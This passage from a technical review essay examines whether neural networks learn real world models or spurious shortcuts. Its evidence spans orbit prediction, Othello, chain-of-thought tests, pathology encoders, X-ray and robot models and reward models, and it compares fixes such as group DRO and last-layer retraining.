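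The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labeled inputs. They record its predictions on other inputs, then repeat the process with new labels, 100 times in all. If m_D is the model fine-tuned on dataset D, two averages over datasets and pairs of inputs summarize the results:

R-IB = average of 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

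D-IB = 1 − average of 1[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB is high if the model treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it treats inputs in different states differently.

As an invented example, suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line with two positions and can step right, step left or stay. The position is the state. The model's rule of thumb is that the walker is at position 2 only if the last move was "right". This rule misplaces a walker who stepped right and then stayed. The table shows the model's predictions for four inputs after fine-tuning on each possible labeling.

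| Labels of positions 1 and 2 | Stay, stay (position 1) | Right, left (position 1) | Stay, right (position 2) | Right, stay (position 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has two pairs of inputs with the same position. The predictions match in 6 of these 8 pairs, so R-IB is 0.75. They also match in 12 of the 16 pairs with different positions, so D-IB is 0.25. A model that used the true position would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, since the two positions have the same label in half of the datasets. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect. Both scores are needed because a model that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB.

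### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these are continuous, they compared the transformer with a reference model that was given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

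They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on many more solar systems and analyzed its predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same procedure found the right law every time for a simple reference model that had the true state.

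The reference model had an advantage because it received the masses. A small planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer couldn't have inferred it from positions. But the missing masses don't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of one, which removes the masses from the problem. They also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong. The claim that the transformer applies a different law to each sample is less secure, because when no short formula fits the predictions well, a search for one can return a different formula each time.

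In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own vector, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs to make the model tolerate its own errors, and varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the shape of the ellipse from the network with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, it could recover the forces better than the ellipse (0.999 against about 0.9).

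So restricting the input can push a network from Kepler's description toward Newton's. But the networks with longer inputs predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accurate predictions alone does not favor Newton's law.

### The walker and the board game

Vafa and colleagues also tested models on a walker moving along a line with up to five positions, and on Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. The models trained only on lists of moves, and at least 99% of their top predictions were legal moves. The table compares pretrained models with models fine-tuned from random weights. LSTM and Mamba-2 are designs that read a sequence step by step and update a running summary of it.

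| Model | Walker, five positions: R-IB | Walker: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, random weights | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

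Pretraining clearly helped the LSTM and Mamba-2 with the walker. In Othello, it made all the models worse at distinguishing boards, and it didn't raise the transformer's R-IB.

One explanation is that the models group boards by their legal next moves, since predicting moves requires no more than that. The pretrained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other models showed the same pattern. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, models often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves.

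The pretrained models did learn something useful about the board. After fine-tuning to predict which player had more tiles, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The inductive bias probe is an unusually hard test because its labels are random, so no simple property of the board predicts them.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

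Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from linear probes, which can't show that the network uses the forces to predict orbits. Suppose a network's internal vector is (a, b) and its output is 2a. A probe can read b perfectly, but b has no effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how such information can be left over from earlier processing. A stronger test changes the information and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the information has the property that *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) calls steerability.

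*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer that counts objects, both by probing its vectors and by replacing them. The researchers took the vector for an object in a picture of two objects and inserted it at the same place in a picture of one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, although probes could barely read the count from such vectors. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the vectors had no effect. The model computes its answer from a separate summary vector, which had probably already received the relevant information from the other vectors by then.

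A probe can also combine information that the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal vectors into components. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of components that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, in a stricter check that chose the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

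Evidence for Othello also comes from editing a model's internal representation of the board. In a 2022 experiment by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, cited in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when that board lay outside the training distribution. This is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' results, because a model can use its board representation to predict moves without relying on it when learning a new task from 100 examples.

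### Written reasoning under distribution shift

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a process called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether these steps reflect a general procedure. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The tasks applied two operations to short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and the other moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA).

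On familiar pairs of operations, both the steps and the answer were right 100% of the time. The table shows results for new pairs, with the two operations labeled "replace" and "move".

| Trained on | Tested on | Steps correct | Answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move, move–replace, move–move | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
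| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move–replace | Replace–move | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models apparently did the first operation correctly and then continued with a familiar pair. In the last two rows, they wrote the steps in the order they had learned, but the answer was still right because the order of these two operations doesn't matter.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained only on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol in the prompt lowered accuracy, mostly when the change affected the string or the names of the operations. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends after fine-tuning on these tasks.

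Zhao and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is largely pattern matching, which breaks down even under moderate shifts. The first two rows support this for these models, because the models had practiced both operations. But some of the other tests were impossible. A model trained only on replace–replace had no way to learn what "move" meant, and it scored 0% on move–move. Fine-tuning with a tiny proportion of examples of the new pair (a ratio of 0.00015) was also generally enough to repair the failures.

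The study's theorem adds little. It bounds the expected loss on new data by the training loss plus 2BΔ and a small sampling term, where B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test problems never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss.

### What robustness to many shifts requires

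Richens and Everitt prove that an agent which does well under enough shifts must have learned a causal model, meaning which variables in its environment influence which others, and with what probabilities. The agent observes part of the environment and makes a decision, and a known utility function U scores the result. In classification, the decision is the predicted label. Let π_σ be the agent's policy under a shift σ, and π*_σ the best possible policy. Suppose that for every shift in a large set,

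E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

The agent's policies then contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The errors in its probabilities shrink to zero as δ does. The theorem has these conditions:

- The set contains every local intervention on the environment's variables, and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value. The variables include all common causes, even ones the agent can't observe.
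- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the conclusion also holds for agents that succeed without knowing.
- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility. This excludes most robots, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended.
- The best policy is not the same for every distribution of the environment's variables.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, which would have probability zero if its parameters were random.

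The first condition is very demanding. A model that predicts ordinary orbits accurately falls far short of it, so the theorem doesn't conflict with Vafa and colleagues' results. Agents that are robust to fewer shifts may need only part of the causal model.

The theorem also concerns what information the agent has, not how the agent stores or uses it. An agent with a vast collection of separate rules would satisfy the theorem as well as one with a single law, as long as the rules gave the right decision under every shift. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce an agent that decides correctly under every shift. If several causal structures fit the training data, the agent can't identify the right one without further assumptions.

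### New mathematics

In 2026, frontier models helped solve problems whose solutions were in no training set. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in a joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. That solution was also in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

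A model can't write a long proof that passes a checker by relying on surface cues, the way it can sometimes guess the answer to a yes-or-no question from its wording. These results are therefore strong evidence that the best systems can reason well beyond their training examples, even though some models fail on reworded problems.

The small models may be a poor guide to frontier models because they are trained differently, not just because they are smaller. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted only positions during pretraining, so it never needed to compute a force. A frontier model trains on text that states Newton's law and applies it to many problems. Developers also train it to solve varied tasks, which makes it more likely to learn rules that work in many settings.

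A model can know a general rule and still not apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet over time and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. The models' estimates of the missing values were mostly poor, although Newton's law of gravitation is in physics textbooks. The test covered only five solar systems.

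A correct proof doesn't show which features the model used to find it. The model could use many narrow rules of thumb to generate steps, most of them useless, and the checker would reject the invalid ones. Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, which could include many failed attempts. He also guided the search. In his announcement, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he chose the simplified starting problem and the setting to extend it to, before Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument is derived from an earlier method for a related problem.

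In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, combines many things people had already tried. At first glance, he thought the full proof took a different approach. Even a proof built entirely from known techniques would show compositional generalization, since nobody had combined them that way before.

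Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check the work. When a model identifies a bird or reads an X-ray, no comparable checker can reject an answer based on a spurious feature.

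## Do the same failures occur in medicine, robotics and reward models?

In pathology, the hospital that supplied a tissue sample can be a spurious feature. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and this shows in the images. If one hospital contributes mostly tumors to the training data and another mostly healthy tissue, a model can predict the diagnosis from the color of the stain.

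### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

Pathology foundation models are usually image encoders trained on millions of small patches from microscope slides. Researchers train simple classifiers on the vectors the encoders produce. PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in Nature Communications in June 2026, measures how strongly hospital differences affect those vectors. It contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centers, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part. The team tested 20 encoders and could identify a patch's hospital from their vectors with 88–98% accuracy.

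That accuracy shows only that the vectors contain the information. PathoROB's robustness index compares its influence with that of biology. For each patch, it looks at the k most similar patches from other slides and counts two kinds:

- SO: same biological class, other hospital
- OS: other biological class, same hospital

The index adds up both counts over all patches:

RI = Σ SO / Σ (SO + OS)

Suppose a tumor patch from hospital A has 11 nearest neighbors: eight tumor patches from A, two from B and one healthy patch from A. The eight don't count, because they could be similar because of either biology or the hospital. Two of the other three match the patch in biology but not hospital, so the index is 2/3. An index of 1 means that all the neighbors that count match only in biology, and 0 means that they all match only in hospital.

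The 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877 in an earlier version of the study, as summarized in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025).

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out a weakness of the index. On PathoROB's lymph-node images, fewer than half of the patches had any neighbor of either kind among their 11 nearest, so the score depended on a different subset for each encoder. They instead compare the average distance d to the five nearest patches of each kind, however far away those are:

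margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

This gives every patch a margin, which is negative when the hospital has the stronger influence. In their own panel of 20 encoders, the share of lymph-node patches with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9% to 99%. Ranking the encoders by this share gave almost the same order as ranking them by the index, so the index is still a reasonable way to compare models.

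### The effect on diagnosis

BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. An earlier paper, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025), classified each patch by its nearest neighbors and examined the neighbors responsible for wrong answers. With five hospitals, about 20% of these neighbors should have come from the patch's own hospital by chance. For an encoder called Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from that hospital.

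PathoROB also includes a test that deliberately creates the shortcut. Researchers train linear probes to predict the diagnosis while increasing the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data from none to complete. The amount of data and the share from each hospital stay the same, and the test data is balanced. Grisi and colleagues applied this test to four encoders that process whole slides, using prostate biopsies from two hospitals. They measured the drop in accuracy as a share of above-chance accuracy, so a fall from 95% to 79% on a two-class task, where chance is 50%, counts as 16/45, or 36%. Averaged over all levels of correlation, the loss ranged from 6.5% to 24.5%. Among the 20 patch encoders, those with higher margins lost less (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93). The relation was weaker at hospitals outside the training data (0.64 to 0.85), where other differences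 also affect accuracy.

However, an encoder that ignores such signatures isn't necessarily more accurate. Ebbert and Della Corte classified patches from nine prostate slides by cancer grade, testing each time on a slide left out of training. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy (59.7%), even though its vectors were also the most reliable for identifying the slide. Virchow2, which had one of the highest robustness scores in earlier studies, tied for the lowest accuracy (47.2%). Nine slides are too few to rank models, but the result shows that a vector can contain both a strong slide signature and useful biological information.

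### Training on the same tissue under different scanners

Two teams have fine-tuned the encoders themselves to reduce the influence of scanners and stains. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that uses a public dataset showing the same 46 kinds of tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners. SPECTRA's loss resembles CLIP's, but it pairs patches with each other rather than images with captions. Given a patch, the model must find the same location under another scanner or stain among 900 candidates. All the candidates share one scanner and stain, so the model can't use either to identify the match.

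Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues report similar gains in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), but had not published their recipe as of September 2026. The table shows the average robustness index for five encoders that both teams fine-tuned.

| Encoder | Before | After, SPECTRA | After, Filiot and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
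| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The SPECTRA team used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so the PathoROB scores are somewhat optimistic, but this is unlikely to explain gains as large as Phikon-v2's. Performance on other tasks, such as predicting gene expression, mostly improved a little. It is less certain whether the fine-tuned encoders also resist shortcuts when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. In Grisi and colleagues' comparison, encoders with a higher index tended to have smaller losses, but those encoders had not been fine-tuned this way.

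### Adding a disease to an X-ray

A chest X-ray model can also use one disease as a shortcut for another, since sicker patients tend to have several diseases. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RoentMod* with counterfactual pairs. They used an image generator to add a disease to a real X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six diseases used in the main tests, the requested disease was visible in 89–99% of cases.

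The researchers then added one disease at a time to X-rays with no recorded findings and ran four diagnostic models on the edited images. All four changed their predictions for diseases the researchers had not tried to add. The foundation model Ark+ was among the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Some of these reactions may be correct, because the readers saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images edited to show other diseases, and in 92% of those edited to show edema (fluid in the lungs). Both foundation models tended to report edema whatever disease had been added, which could be due to a shortcut or to traces of the editing that people can't see. Running normal X-rays through the generator with a request for a normal chest would help to tell these two explanations apart.

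Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. Compared with a model trained only on real X-rays from the same source, its AUC was 3–19% higher on two datasets, and 1–11% higher for five of six diseases in external tests. The image generator had been trained on one of the first two datasets, so part of the gain there may come from that extra information. Unrelated diseases affected the new model's predictions much less, but it tended to underestimate a disease when another was present, probably because each edit had added only one disease. Models trained on much larger collections of real X-rays still did better on external data.

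Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, weakened such correlations without generating new images. They repeated training examples with rare combinations of attributes, such as disease and patient sex. This worked best when they also trained the model to represent the two attributes in separate parts of its feature vector.

### Robot policies that depend on the camera angle

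A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Developers often train policies on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a pool of more than a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three such policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead reached for a Coke can, as in a task from a different part of the training data.

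Xing and colleagues trace this to two properties of the data. Each laboratory's sub-dataset contains few scenes, camera positions and tasks. The sub-datasets also barely overlap, which the paper calls fragmentation. Even if viewpoint and task are independent within every sub-dataset, pooling makes them correlated, because the viewpoint reveals which laboratory an episode came from and therefore which tasks are likely.

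They measure this correlation by normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the viewpoint gives no information about the task and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no viewpoints or tasks, it is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of viewpoint and task within each sub-dataset. The entropy of n equally common options is log₂ n bits. With one viewpoint and one task per sub-dataset, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four of each, C is 8 and the correlation is 1/3. Diversity alone doesn't remove the shortcut, since the viewpoint still rules out half of the tasks. But if both sub-datasets use the same viewpoints equally often, the correlation disappears.

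The researchers tested both properties in simulation. They trained three policies on data that paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions, and another range with another set, then swapped the pairings at test time. Widening the viewpoint ranges or moving them closer together took all three from complete failure to some success. More object positions also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the one that used images alone.

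Adding viewpoints made one policy generalize worse when each task had its own viewpoint. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten, and the policy's success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

They also fine-tuned π₀, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real robot arm with two cameras. Each camera appeared with only one object and instruction. The table shows results when they swapped the pairings. The shortcut score is a human rating of how much the robot did the task associated with the camera instead of the one requested.

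| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original two pairings | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object helped even though it added no examples of the swapped pairings, but it also added new demonstrations, so some of the gain could come from the extra data. The generated images are better evidence that variety helps, because they show existing demonstrations from another angle. These experiments were small and don't identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full OXE collection.

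### Reward models that judge by the text alone

Developers use reward models to score another model's outputs during training, or to choose the best of several answers. A multimodal reward model takes an image, a question and an answer, and outputs a score r. It learns from pairs of answers in which people or another AI system preferred one. The loss is the same as in the two-feature example, with r(preferred) − r(rejected) as the margin.

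Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of three preference datasets and tested it on all three. On the dataset it was trained on, it chose the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on average, but on the other datasets it did so 68.1% of the time. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered in-distribution accuracy by 1.2 points. Removing them only at test time lowered it by 2.8 points, so even models trained with images relied on them very little.

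In the POVID dataset, for example, the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted, so irrelevant description became a sign of a bad answer. A model trained on POVID scored 100% in-distribution but as low as 47.8% out of distribution. Answer length is another possible cue, but text-only models remained accurate after length was balanced.

Li and colleagues tested whether text shortcuts explain the failures under shift by splitting each unfamiliar dataset according to whether a text-only model got the pair right. The multimodal models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. This gap overstates the effect of shortcuts, because some of those pairs are probably difficult or badly labeled, and both kinds of model would fail on them.

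Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the multimodal one and gives each training pair the weight

L_text / (L_text + L)

where L_text and L are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text-only model's loss is 1.5 and the other's is 0.5, the weight is 0.75. If they are 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.25. Training thus concentrates on pairs that text alone can't explain. Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while in-distribution accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The remaining gap may partly reflect differences in how the datasets' creators judged answers.

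The change also helped when reward models picked the best of 64 answers from a vision-language model. On MM-Vet, a test of visual question answering, the model scored 43.4 without selection. An ordinary reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset lowered the score to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

### More data or more varied data?

The stain and scanner in pathology, the camera angle in robotics and the wording of an answer in reward models are spurious features, like the background in a bird photograph. Other diseases on an X-ray are less clearly spurious, because they can be real evidence. For example, edema often occurs with heart disease, so a model that detects edema would lose useful information if it ignored the heart completely.

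More data of the same kind didn't reliably help. In PathoROB, encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692), but larger collections are often more varied too. Phikon-v2 was trained on about ten times as many patches as its predecessor Phikon, yet Filiot and colleagues measured almost the same index for both (0.47 and 0.48). Of the 20 pathology encoders Grisi and colleagues tested, 12 had a lower index on the lymph-node images than DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues found that the amount of preference data was not the decisive factor.

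Varied data helped when it separated the spurious feature from the answer, as with the same tissue under several scanners or the same object from both cameras. When ten viewpoints were tied to ten tasks, the variety created a shortcut instead, as sketches of other classes did for CLIP. Li and colleagues reweighted existing preference data to make better use of its counterexamples, rather than collecting more varied preferences. There may be very few counterexamples to use, since on POVID a model that never saw the images chose the preferred answer 99.5% of the time.

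## Can a classifier be made to use the right feature after pretraining?

Most developers cannot change the data a model was pretrained on, but they can control how they adapt the model to their own task. If they know which feature misleads the model, such as the background in a bird photograph, they can use that knowledge when training a classifier on top of it.

### Minimizing the largest group loss

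Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average in ordinary training with a maximum. Sagawa and colleagues divide the training examples into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature, and solve

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land then matter more than the 3,498 landbirds on land whenever the model does worse on them. The method needs a group label for every training example, so somebody has to name the spurious feature in advance and record it for each picture. It needs no group labels at test time.

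The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example from a random group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. Suppose two groups start with weights of ½ and have losses of 0.1 and 2. With η = 1, one update for each group changes the weights to 0.13 and 0.87.

Changing the training objective is often not enough to make a large network use the right feature. If the network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in all groups, so the highest group loss, which group DRO minimizes, is about as small as the average loss, which ERM minimizes. On CelebA's hair-color task, both objectives gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ERM.

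Sagawa and colleagues got the large gains when they kept the network from fitting all the training data, either by stopping early or by penalizing large weights. With a strong penalty, group DRO scored 84.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds, and ERM scored 21.3%. When a network can't fit all the data, minimizing the average loss sacrifices accuracy on the rare group first. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant, raised group DRO's score to 90.5%. The added term is larger for small groups, whose training loss is a poor guide to their test loss.

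A simpler method gives each group the same total weight throughout training. After broader tuning, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, not far below group DRO's 91.4%. But on MNLI, where negation words are the spurious feature, it reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4% and well below group DRO's 77.7%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a much cheaper method:

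1. Train the whole network with ERM on the original data.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and record the vector it produces for each image in a held-out set.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these vectors, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Repeat with ten balanced samples and average the weights.

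Retraining part of a network can work only if the frozen part represents the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Dominoes, a set of images similar to Shah and colleagues' digits and vehicles. Each image has an easy spurious feature in the top half, a zero or a one, and a harder core feature in the bottom half: a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the network scored 0% on its worst group of mismatched images. A logistic regression on the network's frozen vectors could still tell sevens from nines and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but not cars from trucks. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, the regression recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the spurious feature, even for cars and trucks.

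Waterbirds gave a similar result. A ResNet-50 trained only on birds in their usual settings got 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray. The model started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains dozens of kinds of bird, so some of its bird features probably came from pretraining, an advantage that anyone adapting a foundation model also has.

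The table compares worst-group accuracy on four datasets.

| Dataset (spurious feature) | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (gender) | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MNLI (negation words) | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (mentions of demographic groups) | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Last-layer retraining roughly matches group DRO while using group labels only for the held-out set. But it fits parameters to that held-out data, which group DRO uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues respond that anyone who has such labels should train on them.

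Refitting one layer has less effect on a preference that involves the whole network. Image classifiers often go by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard ResNet-50 went by shape in only 21.4% of such images. Refitting its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this share to 34.0%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the entire network on the altered pictures raised the share classified by shape to 81.4%.

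### Better features or better weights?

Group DRO changes every layer, so it could teach a network better features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by refitting the last layer of networks trained in different ways. Before the refit, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. Afterward, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO. Across six datasets, no group-robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore comes from giving better weights to features that ordinary training also learns.

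In one of the six datasets, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Most of the positive images show a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment, so a model that relies on drains mainly detects patients who already have a diagnosis. The training images had no group labels, so the only comparison with ERM was training that balanced the two classes.

The choice of network and its pretraining mattered more than the robust training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained a stronger pretrained network with ERM, refit its last layer, and reached worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On satellite images, where the groups are world regions and the test images come from later years, the same method correctly labeled only 50% of the images from the worst region, which was still a record at the time.

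### When training weakens the core feature

Waterbirds is a favorable case for last-layer retraining because the bird always determines the label, while the background mismatches it in 5% of training images. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) shows that last-layer retraining can fail when the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. The paper analyzes a two-layer linear network that predicts a number y. The core feature predicts y with an error of variance c. In training, the spurious feature equals y plus noise of variance s. After the shift, the spurious feature is only noise.

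The lowest training loss comes from a mixture of the features, with a share α on the core one:

α = s / (c + s)

If the network compresses both features into a single number, refitting the last layer can only rescale the mixture. When the core feature's weight α is small, recovering the core signal requires a large scale factor, which also amplifies the noise from the spurious feature. In a made-up example where the core signal has variance 10, setting c = 1 and s = 4 gives α = 0.8 and an expected squared error of 1.24 after the refit, close to the minimum of 1. Setting c = 4 and s = 1 gives α = 0.2 and an error of 10.2, well above the minimum of 4.

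Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks trained on Dominoes with added noise. When the core feature was noisier than the spurious one, ERM gave the network a worse representation for retraining than its pretrained weights had. Medical data could easily meet this condition, for instance if doctors often disagree about a diagnosis but nearly all samples from one hospital have the same diagnosis.

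Their remedy first extracts the most prominent features of the data without labels and freezes them. Supervised training then learns the remaining features, and the developer refits the last layer as before. On three datasets with spurious correlations, the remedy beat the other methods by 0.3 to 4.1 points on average. The remedy protects a core feature only if that feature is prominent enough for the unsupervised step to find.

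### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

A balanced held-out set is balanced only for the labeled features. If a second spurious feature remains, removing the first can make the model rely more on the second, which researchers call the Whac-A-Mole problem.

The maximum-margin calculation from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose a picture has a core feature of size 1, a background of size 3 and a second object of size 2, and all three always agree with the label in training. The maximum-margin weights are (1, 3, 2)/14. This classifier fails when only the background disagrees with the label, since the margin is (1 − 9 + 4)/14 = −0.29, but succeeds when only the second object disagrees, with a margin of (1 + 9 − 4)/14 = 0.43.

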